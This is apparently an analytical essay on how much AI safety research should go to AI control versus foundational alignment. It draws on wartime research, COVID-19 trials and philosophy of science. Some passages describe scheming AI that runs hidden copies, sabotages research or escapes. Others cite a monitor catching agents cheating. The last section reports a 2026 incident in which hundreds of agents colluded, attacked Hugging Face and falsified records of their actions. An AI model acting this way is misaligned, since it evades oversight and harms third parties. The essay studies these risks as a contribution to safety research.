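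People had also already done the hardest part, which was deciding what to measure. For each behaviour they chose three to five tests that measured it in different ways. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve the score on a single test instead, the gains did not carry over to other tests. So even where a score exists, the work depends on someone's judgement that the score measures the right thing. Nobody has a test for whether a superintelligence is aligned, and if an AI designed one, people would still have to decide whether to trust the test.

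A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the winning methods came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal their intention to cheat in their reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

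Carlsmith is still hopeful, because people could use AI on testable problems to get better at judging untestable ones. For instance, they could withhold recent string theory results from an AI's training, then see whether physicists from other specialities can reproduce those results with the AI's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and find out which methods help readers spot them. Automated researchers could run enormous numbers of such experiments. Carlsmith thinks people probably need mostly this kind of work, rather than a major conceptual advance, to build AI that matches the best human alignment researchers.

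Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, including one in which an AI hides errors in a collection of research and people try to find them with AI help. Control researchers already test their safeguards in much the same way, so they would be well placed to run it. But a method that finds planted errors may still fail on questions whose answers nobody knows. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing methods can't settle whether it will, and that progress on training AI to make judgements about such questions has been minimal despite considerable effort.

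The difference between scored and unscored research also bears on the worry that companies will use controlled AI to speed up capability research. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options. That is true, but AI will probably speed up capability research more than safety research, because capability research has more scores to improve. When an attempt at capability research fails, the company usually just loses time and money and tries again.

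### Whether control hides the warning

If nobody can check the answers, the safe course is not to build superintelligence, but companies and governments would need a strong reason not to build it. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit argues that control could take away such a reason.

Kulveit points out that societies already resist takeovers; overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, isn't easy. He thinks most rogue AI systems stopped by control would have failed anyway, but in public and with enough damage to frighten people into action. If a company stops the AI first, it will probably announce that its safety systems worked as designed, and nobody will do much. In the comments, he compares control to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not the largest ones. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so the largest floods do more harm than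 they would have done without the dam.

Greenblatt gave the best answer, which was that he would be surprised if people got more evidence of misbehaviour by no longer looking for it. Kulveit's argument depends on incidents that control would have prevented, that would alarm the public, and that carry little risk of their own. Greenblatt doubted that there would be many. An AI seeking power might run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company, sabotage research or manipulate the staff. Outsiders would see none of this, so without control there would be no warning. Only an escape might cause more alarm if nobody stopped it early, but he expected a capable AI to avoid obvious damage until it had a good chance of winning.

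Kulveit replied that it matters who has the evidence. A safety team that catches an AI misbehaving knows something the public doesn't, and he doubted that any company would shut down over it. He noted that aviation became safe because fatal accidents forced governments to act on problems people in the industry already knew about.

The events of 2026 give both Kulveit and Greenblatt some support. The Hugging Face breach was the kind of medium-sized public incident Kulveit expected and Greenblatt thought unlikely, and governments and companies did react to it. But the agents weren't scheming, so the breach is little evidence of how a careful schemer would behave. Companies were also more open about other incidents than Kulveit predicted, although only after a breach that nobody could hide.

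Greenblatt's answer is convincing about sabotage and hidden copies, which the public would never have seen anyway. It is weaker about what happens after a company catches an AI misbehaving. If the company keeps quiet, control has removed the danger for the moment, but the public gets no warning. A duty to report what the monitors catch would address much of Kulveit's objection without requiring anyone to let an AI escape first.

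## Compare the choice with earlier research done to a deadline

Researchers have put off hard questions before to meet a deadline. During the Second World War, the American government's research office mostly chose problems that scientists could solve in time to affect the war. In 2020, doctors rushed to test whether existing drugs would help people with COVID-19. Both groups chose work that looked feasible with the tools they had, as control researchers do. The wartime office largely succeeded, but doctors learned very little from most of the COVID-19 trials.

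### Choosing what could help in the same war

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons. A year later the committee became a branch of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush led and which also covered medicine. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how OSRD paid universities and companies to do the research, spending over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts by mid-1946.

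Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help win the war. He ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready, and he saw the rockets as weapons for a later war. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's senior colleagues, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. Once the crisis came, he wrote, "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". Greenblatt and Shlegeris apply nearly the same test when they argue that control needs no fundamental breakthrough.

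Radar fitted the condition well. Physicists already understood how radio waves travel and reflect, but their equipment was too primitive at the very high frequencies the military needed. In 1940 British scientists brought the cavity magnetron, a compact source of powerful microwaves, to the United States, and Bush's original committee set up a laboratory at MIT to use it. The laboratory grew to nearly 4,000 people and worked on more than 100 radar systems. Its staff went to the front to see how the sets performed, and improved them step by step.

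OSRD backed an ambitious penicillin project and a modest one at the same time. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, and a team at Oxford had purified the active substance ten years later. When Howard Florey of that team came to America for help in 1941, the main difficulty was making enough of it. Chemists took on the ambitious project of working out the molecule's structure and synthesising it, and some promised results within months. Drug companies tried to grow the mould in much larger quantities. The chemists failed, but on Gross and Sampat's figures the companies went from making enough for about 40 patients a month in 1942 to enough for about 650,000 in June 1945. The chemists' work may even have slowed the companies, which hesitated to build plants that successful synthesis could make obsolete.

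The malaria programme depended even more on what already existed. Japan's seizure of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all of America's quinine, the standard treatment. Researchers tested over 14,000 other compounds in animals and 80 in people, but the best known result, chloroquine, came too late for the war. Soldiers instead took atabrine, which had been on sale for years. Soldiers had resisted it because it discoloured the skin and upset the stomach. In 1943 researchers established that it was safe and effective, General MacArthur more or less ordered his men to take it, and malaria fell sharply by 1944.

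Control researchers could take some encouragement from atabrine. Much of their work also consists of adapting existing methods, in their case from computer security, and showing that they are good enough. But a general had to make the soldiers take the pills, and control researchers have no authority over the companies that would have to use their safeguards.

### The exception was the bomb

The atomic bomb complicates the use of OSRD as a precedent for choosing solvable problems. Bush's original committee disagreed about whether fission research was worth funding during the war. A committee of outside physicists supported it but warned that useful results would probably take years. Bush funded it because the possible gain was so large.

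He also accepted a lot of waste. By May 1942 scientists were pursuing five methods of producing material for a bomb, and the programme's leaders proposed building pilot plants for all five before anyone had shown that any of them would work. That December, a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, but their reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. OSRD handed the work to the army's Manhattan Project in May 1943, and the army tested a bomb in July 1945.

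Physicists discovered fission, a surprise in basic science, in the late 1930s and turned it into a weapon in well under a decade. This counts against Hobbhahn's view that starting with fundamentals is too risky on short timelines. If something similar happened in the study of AI goals, even a researcher who expects powerful AI in the early 2030s might see the results in time.

However, physics was a mature science in Kuhn's sense. When physicists found that the fragments of a split uranium nucleus weighed less than the original, they knew the missing mass had become energy and could calculate how much. They still had a huge amount of work to do, but they could state most of the remaining problems precisely and recognise the answers. Researchers who made an equally surprising discovery about an AI's goals would have no such theory to help them interpret it. The bomb is therefore a good reason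 to fund a few long shots, but a weaker reason to expect them to succeed on schedule.

### What the wartime scientists had used up

Bush (1945) did not conclude in *Science—the Endless Frontier* that peacetime research should be run the same way. He credited the war's medical advances to a large backlog of data from basic research in many fields, and told the president that "we have been living on our fat". He also warned that the war had diverted scientists from fundamental problems more than most people realised.

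The country was also short of new scientists, because it had put nearly all its physically fit graduate students into the military unless they were doing war research. Bush expected it to have about 17,000 fewer people with advanced scientific degrees by 1955 as a result. Nobody could fix this quickly, since a doctorate took at least six years from the start of college.

He therefore proposed an agency that would pay for basic research at universities and could commit money for five years or more. The agency had to be independent, because he thought research always suffered when it competed with an organisation's day-to-day operations. Industry would not fill the gap, and America could no longer rely on a ravaged Europe for new ideas.

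Bush was an interested party. Gross and Sampat note that he and other advisers drafted the letter in which Roosevelt asked him for the report, partly to counter a senator's rival plan for funding science. Much of what historians know about OSRD also comes from people who ran it and had views to promote. And nobody can say what America's scientists would have discovered between 1940 and 1945 if they had been left alone. But part of Bush's argument doesn't depend on his word, because radar, the bomb, penicillin and atabrine all started from discoveries made before OSRD existed.

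AI control has a backlog of this kind for its own problem, in computer security and years of experience with testing software. There is very little backlog for the questions it defers. If control succeeds completely, people will have useful AI systems to work on aligning a superintelligence, but they will be like a wartime office with laboratories and money but no prewar physics. Nesov's case for starting long projects now is in effect a case for building up that backlog while there is time.

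Bush thought medicine showed where such a backlog comes from. He expected progress on cancer to come from fundamental discoveries in unrelated subjects, perhaps to the surprise of the people who made them. Kuhn would later use cancer as an example of a pressing problem that might not be a puzzle. Later campaigns, including the American "war on cancer", nevertheless took inspiration from the Manhattan Project. That project is a poor model for a field that lacks the basic science, because the army took over the work on fission only after OSRD's researchers had established the science.

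Bush also noted in his report that many leaders of the radar effort had been studying the atomic nucleus before the war. They switched from fundamental research to radar when the emergency came. Delaney, who suggests planning for early dates, thinks it is easier to switch from a short plan to a long one, but these physicists switched from long-term work to urgent work. However, they were experimenters used to building complicated equipment. A theorist who works mainly on paper might find it harder to become useful to a control team at short notice.

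Switching back may be harder for a whole country than for a physicist. Gross and Sampat (2020) found in *America, Jump-started* that OSRD's funding of inventions had helped create clusters of high-technology industry, with effects that lasted at least until the 1970s. American invention as a whole shifted permanently towards the technologies OSRD had funded. Many people benefited, but the shift shows that a choice made for an emergency can shape research long after the emergency is over. If timelines turn out to be long, we shouldn't assume that researchers trained in control and their funders will return to foundational questions on their own.

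### The verdict depends on the dates

Two historians could both have their facts right and still divide the credit for penicillin differently, depending on where they began the story. Most of the credit would go to planning and production if the story began in 1941, but much more would go to Fleming, who had no wartime deadline, if it began in 1929.

Whether such research seems successful also depends on when it is judged. In 1945 the attempt to synthesise penicillin looked like a failure, and the search for new malaria drugs had produced nothing that soldiers used. In the following decade, chemists drew on the wartime work to develop important new penicillins, and chloroquine transformed the treatment of malaria. Both projects were well worth the money, though neither met Bush's condition of helping to win the war.

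People who compare control with foundational research face the same difficulty. Over two or three years, control will nearly always look better, because its researchers choose problems they can finish in that time. Over twenty years, foundational research might well come out ahead. Judging it over two years would be unfair, but so would allowing it twenty if AI makes it irrelevant in five. The right period is the time left before people need the answers, so this history can't settle the choice for anyone still unsure about timelines.

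### Thousands of small trials

When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, testing existing drugs was an obvious choice of problem. The drugs were already available, doctors knew how to run trials, and there were many patients. By Kuhn's standards, this was a much better puzzle than control is. Yet Tikkinen, Malekzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 clinical trials*, judged that most of the more than 2,000 planned drug studies had delivered little or no directly useful information.

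The most common fault was that trials were too small. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* covered trials registered by 3 April 2020, and the median randomised trial planned to enrol 134 patients. According to the review, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cut deaths among hospital patients from 20% to 15%, a trial would need 906 patients who got the drug and 906 who didn't. A trial of 134 could easily miss a drug that prevented a quarter of deaths, or make a useless drug look promising by luck.

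Many researchers also tested the same drugs. *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019* found that, by June 2020, 132 of 562 randomised trials involved chloroquine or its close relatives, a family of drugs that the wartime malaria programme had helped to establish. If each had enrolled 134 patients, the total would have been nearly 18,000, enough for almost ten trials of the size needed in the example above.

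*Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* criticises researchers for relying on substitute measures, which give quicker results, instead of recording deaths and time spent in hospital. Janet Woodcock, then acting head of the American drug regulator, reported that only 5% of trials were both randomised and large enough to give a statistically sound answer, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *More Collaborative Clinical Trials Sought to Combat COVID-19*.

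A few large trials produced most of the useful results. RECOVERY, a British trial that compared several treatments across many hospitals, found that hydroxychloroquine didn't help. It also found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. The drug that helped in time was, like atabrine, one that doctors already had.

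Preparation also helped. According to material submitted to REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research, the epidemic specialist Peter Horby heard of the first cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 through an existing research network. Within days he was holding daily calls with colleagues in China, and together they ran the first randomised trials of treatments for COVID-19.

Most of the doctors who ran the small trials had made a reasonable choice. Each had a question that mattered, a method that worked and enough patients to start. The problem was that thousands of people made the same choice without coordinating. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) compares the two emergencies and treats the choice between setting priorities centrally and setting them locally as one of the main trade-offs. OSRD's medical branch let laboratories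 propose projects, but it had committees of specialists grade them and circulated results among the researchers it funded. In 2020 the American government successfully coordinated vaccine development, paying for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Gross and Sampat think work on treatments and other COVID-19 problems could have benefited from similar direction.

A control researcher who tests one safeguard on one model in one artificial setting could end up like the doctor with 134 patients. The study may be competent and quick but still too narrow for a company to use in deciding whether to rely on the safeguard. A hundred such studies would help only if researchers designed them to be combined. Control is still a small field, and a few organisations do much of the work, so it should be easier to coordinate than medicine was in 2020.

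But the comparison also makes control look better than it is. RECOVERY could settle disputes about treatments by counting deaths, and its researchers could make the answer more reliable by enrolling more patients. Control researchers can run more staged attacks, but they can't test more models that are really scheming, so they have to rely on a substitute measure. Better coordination would save the field a lot of duplicated work, but it wouldn't solve that problem.

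### Time to correct mistakes

Society as a whole could recover from bad choices in both emergencies. Many patients took hydroxychloroquine for nothing, but within months doctors had an answer they could use in treating later patients. When a radar set failed, engineers could modify the next one. After the war the country still had time to replenish its basic research, even though Congress took five years to create the National Science Foundation, the nearest thing to the agency Bush had asked for.

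Control may have its own version of those postwar years, a period when people use controlled AI to work on the deferred questions. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think it could last only six months or a year. AI may do research far faster than people did in 1945, but somebody still has to judge the results, and people who can do that could take years to train. Bush's figure for a scientist was six years. If the field needs more of these people in 2030, most will have to start learning before anyone knows whether control works.

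Bush's account of the air war contains a closer parallel to the limit of AI control. He described a continual contest in which each new radar device provoked a countermeasure. Three devices developed during the war defeated the V-1, the flying bomb that Germany launched at London. Nobody found a device that could stop the V-2 rocket, and the attacks ended only when Allied troops captured the launch sites. London could survive the V-2 attacks until then, but people would have to stop an AI that no safeguard can contain before its first attack.

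## Set control's share of the research effort

People who agree that control is worth doing can still disagree about whether twenty researchers or five hundred should work on it. Nobody has the authority to set that number for the whole AI safety field, so control's share depends on separate decisions by companies, funders and researchers.

### What each side has asked for

Greenblatt and Shlegeris wrote for Redwood Research in 2024 that control was worth investing in "to an extent at least similar to alignment". A year later, Shlegeris told Wentworth that he found Wentworth's essay very unconvincing as an argument for giving control less than, say, 20% of all safety research. Wentworth named no figure, but he thinks control has little effect on the total risk because he expects slop to do far more harm than scheming.

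Shlegeris's two statements are about shares of different totals. In the 2024 essay, "alignment" mostly means preventing scheming. If that work is a fifth of safety research, giving control another fifth would satisfy both statements. But if "alignment" means all work on making AI behave well, the 2024 statement implies that control should get close to half the field. The boundary between alignment and control is also vague, since Redwood considers many projects that people call alignment highly relevant to control.

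Shlegeris says he hasn't justified a number in detail anywhere. He thinks the importance of stopping early schemers is fairly intuitive, and that a proper estimate would require a detailed forecast of how powerful AI will develop. That is reasonable, but it means the 20% figure is a judgement that isn't derived from such a forecast.

One commenter on Wentworth's essay guessed that control might be five to ten times less important than dealing with slop, but said that both problems must eventually be solved to get good research from AI. Even if both must be solved, that doesn't determine how much of the research effort each should get.

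### A model with two dangerous stages

Another reader assigned numbers to Wentworth's two-stage picture, putting the risk at 10% for early transformative AI and 99% for superintelligence. The chance of surviving both is then 0.9 × 0.01, or 9 in 1,000.

The reader also assumed that control addresses the early stage, that alignment addresses the later one, and that a billion dollars spent on either doubles the odds of surviving its stage. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Spending the money on control improves the early odds from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, which cuts the early risk to about 5% and raises overall survival to 9.5 in 1,000. Spending it on alignment improves the later odds from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99. The later risk falls only from 99% to about 98%, but overall survival doubles to 18 in 1,000.

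The reader was right that the model supports spending billions on both control and alignment, because even an extra 1-in-2,000 chance of saving everyone would be cheap at a billion dollars. But anyone with only one billion to spend would do 18 times as much good by spending it on alignment, so the model also supports Wentworth on how much control work to do first.

The same calculation works for any level of risk. If the chance of surviving a stage is s, the odds are s/(1 − s). Doubling the odds raises the chance to 2s/(1 + s), an increase by a factor of 2/(1 + s). This factor is almost 2 when s is close to zero and almost 1 when s is close to one. The overall chance of survival rises by the same factor, so equal effort achieves more at the more dangerous stage.

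Nobody has to share Wentworth's pessimism to get this result. The table keeps the early risk at 10% and varies the later risk.

| Risk at the later stage | Rise in overall survival from a billion on control | Rise in overall survival from a billion on alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 5% | 98% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |

These are relative increases. If the later risk is 50%, for example, overall survival starts at 45%. Control raises it to about 47%, and alignment raises it to 60%.

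Each additional billion achieves less, so the best share for control also depends on the total budget. If the later risk is 50%, the first four billion should go to alignment and the fifth to control. Control then gets 20% of a five-billion budget and 30% of a ten-billion one. The 20% figure matches Shlegeris's only by coincidence. If the later risk is 99%, all of the first ten billion should go to alignment.

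### The assumption that decides the result

All these results depend on the assumption that a billion dollars doubles the odds at either stage. It implies that control and alignment are equally tractable, which is the point in dispute.

Suppose a billion dollars still doubles the early odds but improves the later ones by less. If the later risk is 50%, the two fields are equally good when a billion on alignment improves the later odds by about 11%. If the later risk is 99%, the figure is about 5%. Even 5% might seem generous to someone who thinks nobody knows how to begin aligning a superintelligence, though someone who expects a good theory to change everything would find it far too low. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars improves either set of odds, so people can use the model to justify almost any share.

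Greenblatt and Shlegeris's claim that control is more tractable applies only to the risk from scheming models, and in the reader's model most of that risk falls in the early stage. The claim is therefore a reason to favour control when dividing early-stage effort, but it is much weaker evidence about how much effort the early stage should get.

The model also leaves out the main hope of control's proponents, that controlled AI will help with the later stage. A billion on control could match a billion on alignment if it improved the later odds as well as doubling the early ones. With a later risk of 50%, it would have to improve those odds by about 73%, cutting the risk to about 37%. That is a large improvement, and it depends on whether people can tell good research from slop. Anyone confident that people can do this should want a much larger share for control than the table suggests.

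### Kitcher's molecule

In the two-stage model, people have to succeed twice. Philosophers of science have looked more closely at problems where several methods might work and one success is enough. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes a hypothetical group of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that using X-rays gives a chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building would have revealed the structure, so they have not found it.

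Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the group would have done better if some of them had chosen the less promising method. The reason is that each extra person on a method usually adds less than the one before. One version of Kitcher's model gives a method with n people working on it a chance of success of p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance it would have with unlimited people, and k is how quickly it responds to extra people. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. If N people are available, the best number to put on the more promising method is

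n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 researchers and k is 0.05. With unlimited people, one method would have a 60% chance of success and the other 20%. If all 100 use the better method, the chance of success is about 60%. If 61 use it and 39 use the other, the chance rises to 74%. So nearly two-fifths of the researchers should work on a method that is only a third as promising.

A small field should assign a smaller share of its researchers to the weaker method. With 20 researchers and the same figures, all of them should use the better method. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. Dividing researchers among several such methods can leave all of them understaffed.

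He then asks how a group could reach a good division without anyone in charge. Suppose the researchers are selfish and want a prize that goes to whoever finds the structure, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Some will move to the less popular method because they would have fewer rivals there. In the example, they settle at about 85 on the more popular method and 15 on the other, which gives a 70% chance of success. Selfish researchers therefore get most of the improvement that an ideal planner could achieve.

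Selfishness works less well when a method needs a critical mass of researchers, because one who switches alone gains nothing. Kitcher suggests that the head of a laboratory could solve this by moving a whole group at once. Similarly, a funder who wants more work on a neglected question in AI safety might do better to fund a team than to fund single researchers in several places. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues more generally that a good division depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on individual incentives.

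Kitcher's argument applies best to scheming by early AI, where Redwood reasons that success at either alignment or control is enough. Some people should therefore work on each, even if everyone agrees which is more promising.

Kitcher's argument is less useful for superintelligence, because he assumes people can recognise a correct answer when they see one. If they can't, a second method might just give them another wrong answer to believe.

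He also makes an exception that matters under short timelines. When scientists have to choose between two rival theories, he finds roughly that they should divide their effort if

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

where q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each theory is true, and p is the chance that the true one overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. The value of having had everyone on the true theory from the start is u₁, and u₂ is the smaller value of settling the question after dividing the effort. If people need to act soon, u₁ may be much larger than u₂, and it can be better for everyone to back the favourite.

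However, that works only if there is a clear favourite. When the two theories are equally likely, the right-hand side is zero and dividing the effort is better, no matter how urgent the problem is. Control researchers and their critics disagree so much about which work is more promising that the field as a whole has no clear favourite, even if most people in it do.

The minority can be very small. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks this was better than having nobody work on it, whether or not du Toit's choice was reasonable at the time.

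### Why researchers crowd into quick problems

Kitcher's selfish chemists spread out because they all want the same prize. When problems differ in difficulty and value, competition can have the opposite effect. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) modelled firms choosing what to invent and found that the firms race to make easy but less valuable discoveries.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two teams can each choose between a quick problem and a hard one. The quick problem is worth 4 points, and either team is certain to solve it. The hard one is worth 10, but a team has only a 15% chance of solving it. If one team is already working on the quick problem, a second team that joins has an even chance of finishing first, so joining is worth 2 points to it on average. The hard problem is worth only 1.5 points to it on average, so it joins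 the race. But its work adds nothing, because the first team would have solved the quick problem anyway. If the second team had chosen the hard problem, the two teams' combined work would have been worth 1.5 points more on average.

A crisis can make this worse. In *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020) argue that the high rewards attract more competitors, who then shift towards inventions that are less promising but quicker to finish. They studied the early months of COVID-19, when firms could work on vaccines or treatments, and on new compounds or existing ones. In later work, they estimated that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines between January and June 2020 if a planner had been acting for society as a whole. Racing explained only a small part of that difference, which arose mostly because a vaccine was worth much more to society than its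 maker could expect to earn.

Researchers sometimes crowd into problems because the returns are high, rather than because the problems are quick to solve. In *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021), competitors put too much effort into the problems with the highest returns and tackle them too soon. These models therefore don't show that every popular problem is easy.

Control could attract many researchers because they can finish a study in months and companies have had an obvious use for the results since the summer of 2026. An academic who spends five years studying what makes an AI's goals stable may have nothing to show an employer. But crowding does harm mainly when researchers do work that others would have done anyway. If control has many open questions and few researchers, another researcher may add a great deal, even if she chose the field because its studies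 are quick.

The difference between what work is worth to society and what it earns may matter more here, as it did with vaccines. Companies have less reason to pay for a theory of AI goals than for monitoring their own agents, partly because the theory would also help their competitors.

Ordinary rewards may not correct this. Bryan and Lemus conclude that policies have to account for inventions people could have made but didn't, and that patents and prizes may fail because they don't account for these. Similarly, a prize for the best safety paper of the year would reward work on a problem somebody had already chosen. A funder who wants to correct the balance has to look for problems that nobody is proposing to work on.

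### How many people work on what

The best available breakdown is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year ending November 2025. It gives estimates in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

| Kind of research | Estimated full-time equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| Improving models' behaviour by repeated training and adjustment | More than 500 |
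| Working out how neural networks compute their answers | 100–200 |
| Monitoring the reasoning that models write out | 10–100 |
| Control | 5–50 |
| Most areas of theory, each | 1–10 |

Control was a small field on these figures, although the highest estimate is ten times the lowest. The review gives estimates for eight of the nine areas in its theory section, and they add up to between 14 and 73 people. That total is probably too high, because the same person can be counted in several areas. Even so, control and theory seem to have been roughly the same size, and both were tiny compared with the work of adjusting existing models. The review also lists 22 pieces of work under control and 65 under theory, so control had not displaced theory in published work.

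*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 on non-technical work. Measured against those 600, control's share was between 1% and 8%. But the analysis and Arb Research clearly use different definitions, since Arb Research puts more than 500 people in its largest category alone. The total of 600 may also be too low, which would make control's share smaller. A reader objected that the analysis had missed dozens of organisations, and its author agreed to add the ones the reader had listed.

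The choice of which work to count as control affects its share as much as the totals do. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is one way to catch a schemer, and counting it as control would raise the range from 5–50 to 15–150. Arb Research also lists more than 100 people working on safeguards against misuse and other harmful behaviour, and some of their tools would be useful for control.

Arb Research says it spent about two hours on each entry in its review, used only public information, and mostly captured work that is already clear enough to write papers about. The review therefore probably undercounts early theoretical work and private control work inside companies. It also ends before the incidents of 2026 and the companies' response to them, so control may well have a larger share of the research effort now.

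Funding is harder to trace than headcount. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) aimed to show funders what others had already paid for, and how much, but notes that this "proves to be hard". The 2025 edition does not compile public funding figures. It does list a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, which offered $40 million across 21 research areas. That total doesn't show how much any one area received. An even split would be a little under $2 million each, but grants rarely divide evenly.

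Even a full list of grants would miss most of what companies spend, including the computing power their safety teams use. Computing power may matter more than salaries if AI systems do much of the research. Arb Research gives figures for five companies, and at each one the safety team made up less than 5% of the staff. A company could do more for both control and alignment by raising that share than by moving people between the two.

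### Where the next researchers should go

Shlegeris's 20% would have meant about 120 of the 600 people in the 2025 estimate, more than twice the highest estimate for control. Even half his figure would have meant about 60, still above that estimate. On those numbers, a fairly sceptical reader could have supported growth in control, though one as sceptical as Wentworth would not have.

That doesn't justify moving people out of theory. Foundational questions had about as few people as control, and under the two-stage model they take priority if the two are equally tractable and the later danger is greater. Even a reader who doubts that they are equally tractable should want enough theorists to find out. Closing down control would not have helped theory much either, since it would have freed at most about 50 people, many of whom are probably better at running experiments.

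It makes more sense to recruit for both from the much larger group that adjusts existing models, or to train new people. Companies will pay for most of that group's work anyway, because customers want models that behave well. Companies also increasingly have reasons to pay for control of their current agents. A charitable funder should therefore favour control studies that companies are unlikely to commission, such as independent tests that might show that a company's safeguards are inadequate.

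Researchers and funders don't need to aim for the same share of control work. An experienced security engineer can start on control immediately but might take years to become a useful theorist, so she should probably choose control even if she thinks the field needs more theory. Funders can wait for people to train, and MacAskill and Taylor argue that funders may do more good if AI arrives later, so funders have reason to put a larger part of their money into foundational questions.

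## Review the choice: signs of progress and signs of narrowing

Someone who joins a control team in 2026 will want to know by 2028 whether to stay. She needs signs she can read before the work is finished. Asking whether an AI has caused a catastrophe won't help her much, because if none has, control may have worked, or no AI may have tried anything serious. Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan, two philosophers who wrote partly in response to Kuhn, looked for such early signs in the history of science.

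### Lakatos on repairs and Laudan on pursuit

Lakatos set out his test in 1970, in the volume he edited with Musgrave. He thought people should judge whole research programmes rather than single theories. A programme has a hard core of claims that its members agree not to give up, surrounded by a belt of assumptions that they can give up. When a prediction fails, they change something in the belt. Every programme needs such repairs, so Lakatos judged a programme by their results. It is progressive if the repairs lead to predictions of new facts, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only account for facts already known.

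One of Lakatos's examples was Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758. It did, after both men had died. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in an advanced industrial country. When it happened in Russia instead, they explained why, but Lakatos complained that such explanations always came after the event.

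The hard core of control is roughly the claim that people can safely get useful work out of an AI they don't trust. The protective belt consists of assumptions about how the AI will misbehave and which safeguards will stop it. Control researchers will have to revise some of these assumptions, and it is fair to ask them what the revised versions predict.

Lakatos set no time limit for leaving a degenerating research programme, because such programmes sometimes recover. He thought a scientist could reasonably stay as long as she was honest about the programme's record. Feyerabend objected that scientists can't use a standard with no time limit to decide when to leave. Lakatos answered that scientists may take the risk of staying, but journals and funders may refuse to support them. That answer is of some use to a funder, but a control researcher working to a deadline has to choose the review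 dates herself.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from finding it worth pursuing. He thought scientists should accept whichever approach has solved the most important problems so far, but may reasonably work on one that is solving problems faster, even if it has solved only a few. In the early nineteenth century, for example, chemists had good reason to work on John Dalton's atomic theory before they had good reason to believe it.

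In Laudan's terms, a company that relies on a safeguard to contain a dangerous model accepts control, while a researcher who joins the field only pursues it. Fast progress justifies joining the field but not relying on the safeguard. The researcher should still be careful about how she measures speed, because a team that builds a test environment and then improves its own scores in it has solved a problem that nobody had before the environment was built. Laudan gave important problems more weight for a similar reason.

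Neither philosopher was writing about safeguards, but their distinctions suggest six things to look for.

| Sign | Suggests | What to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions borne out | Progress | Researchers say in advance how models will misbehave or which safeguards will hold, and are right |
| Results that others adopt | Progress | Companies and other laboratories build on the results and change decisions because of them |
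| A widening set of questions | Progress | Researchers take up threats they had set aside |
| Limits that stop being mentioned | Narrowing | New work drops the warning that control fails against strong enough AI |
| Success only on the field's own tests | Narrowing | Scores improve, but nobody compares them with real incidents or outside attackers |
| Recruits who never meet the deferred questions | Narrowing | New researchers can run an evaluation but can't say what control leaves unsolved |

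### Predictions and the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far of control researchers' predictions. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR and Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

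The test's designers had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents had found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but believed the automated scorer would also check how they got them. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI wasn't checking how the agents got their answers, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

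Greenblatt and Shlegeris had argued since 2024 that companies should prepare for AI that deliberately gets round safety measures, and these agents deliberately got round them. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. They also worked together, as evaluators usually assume copies of a scheming model will. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% soon took part. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications.

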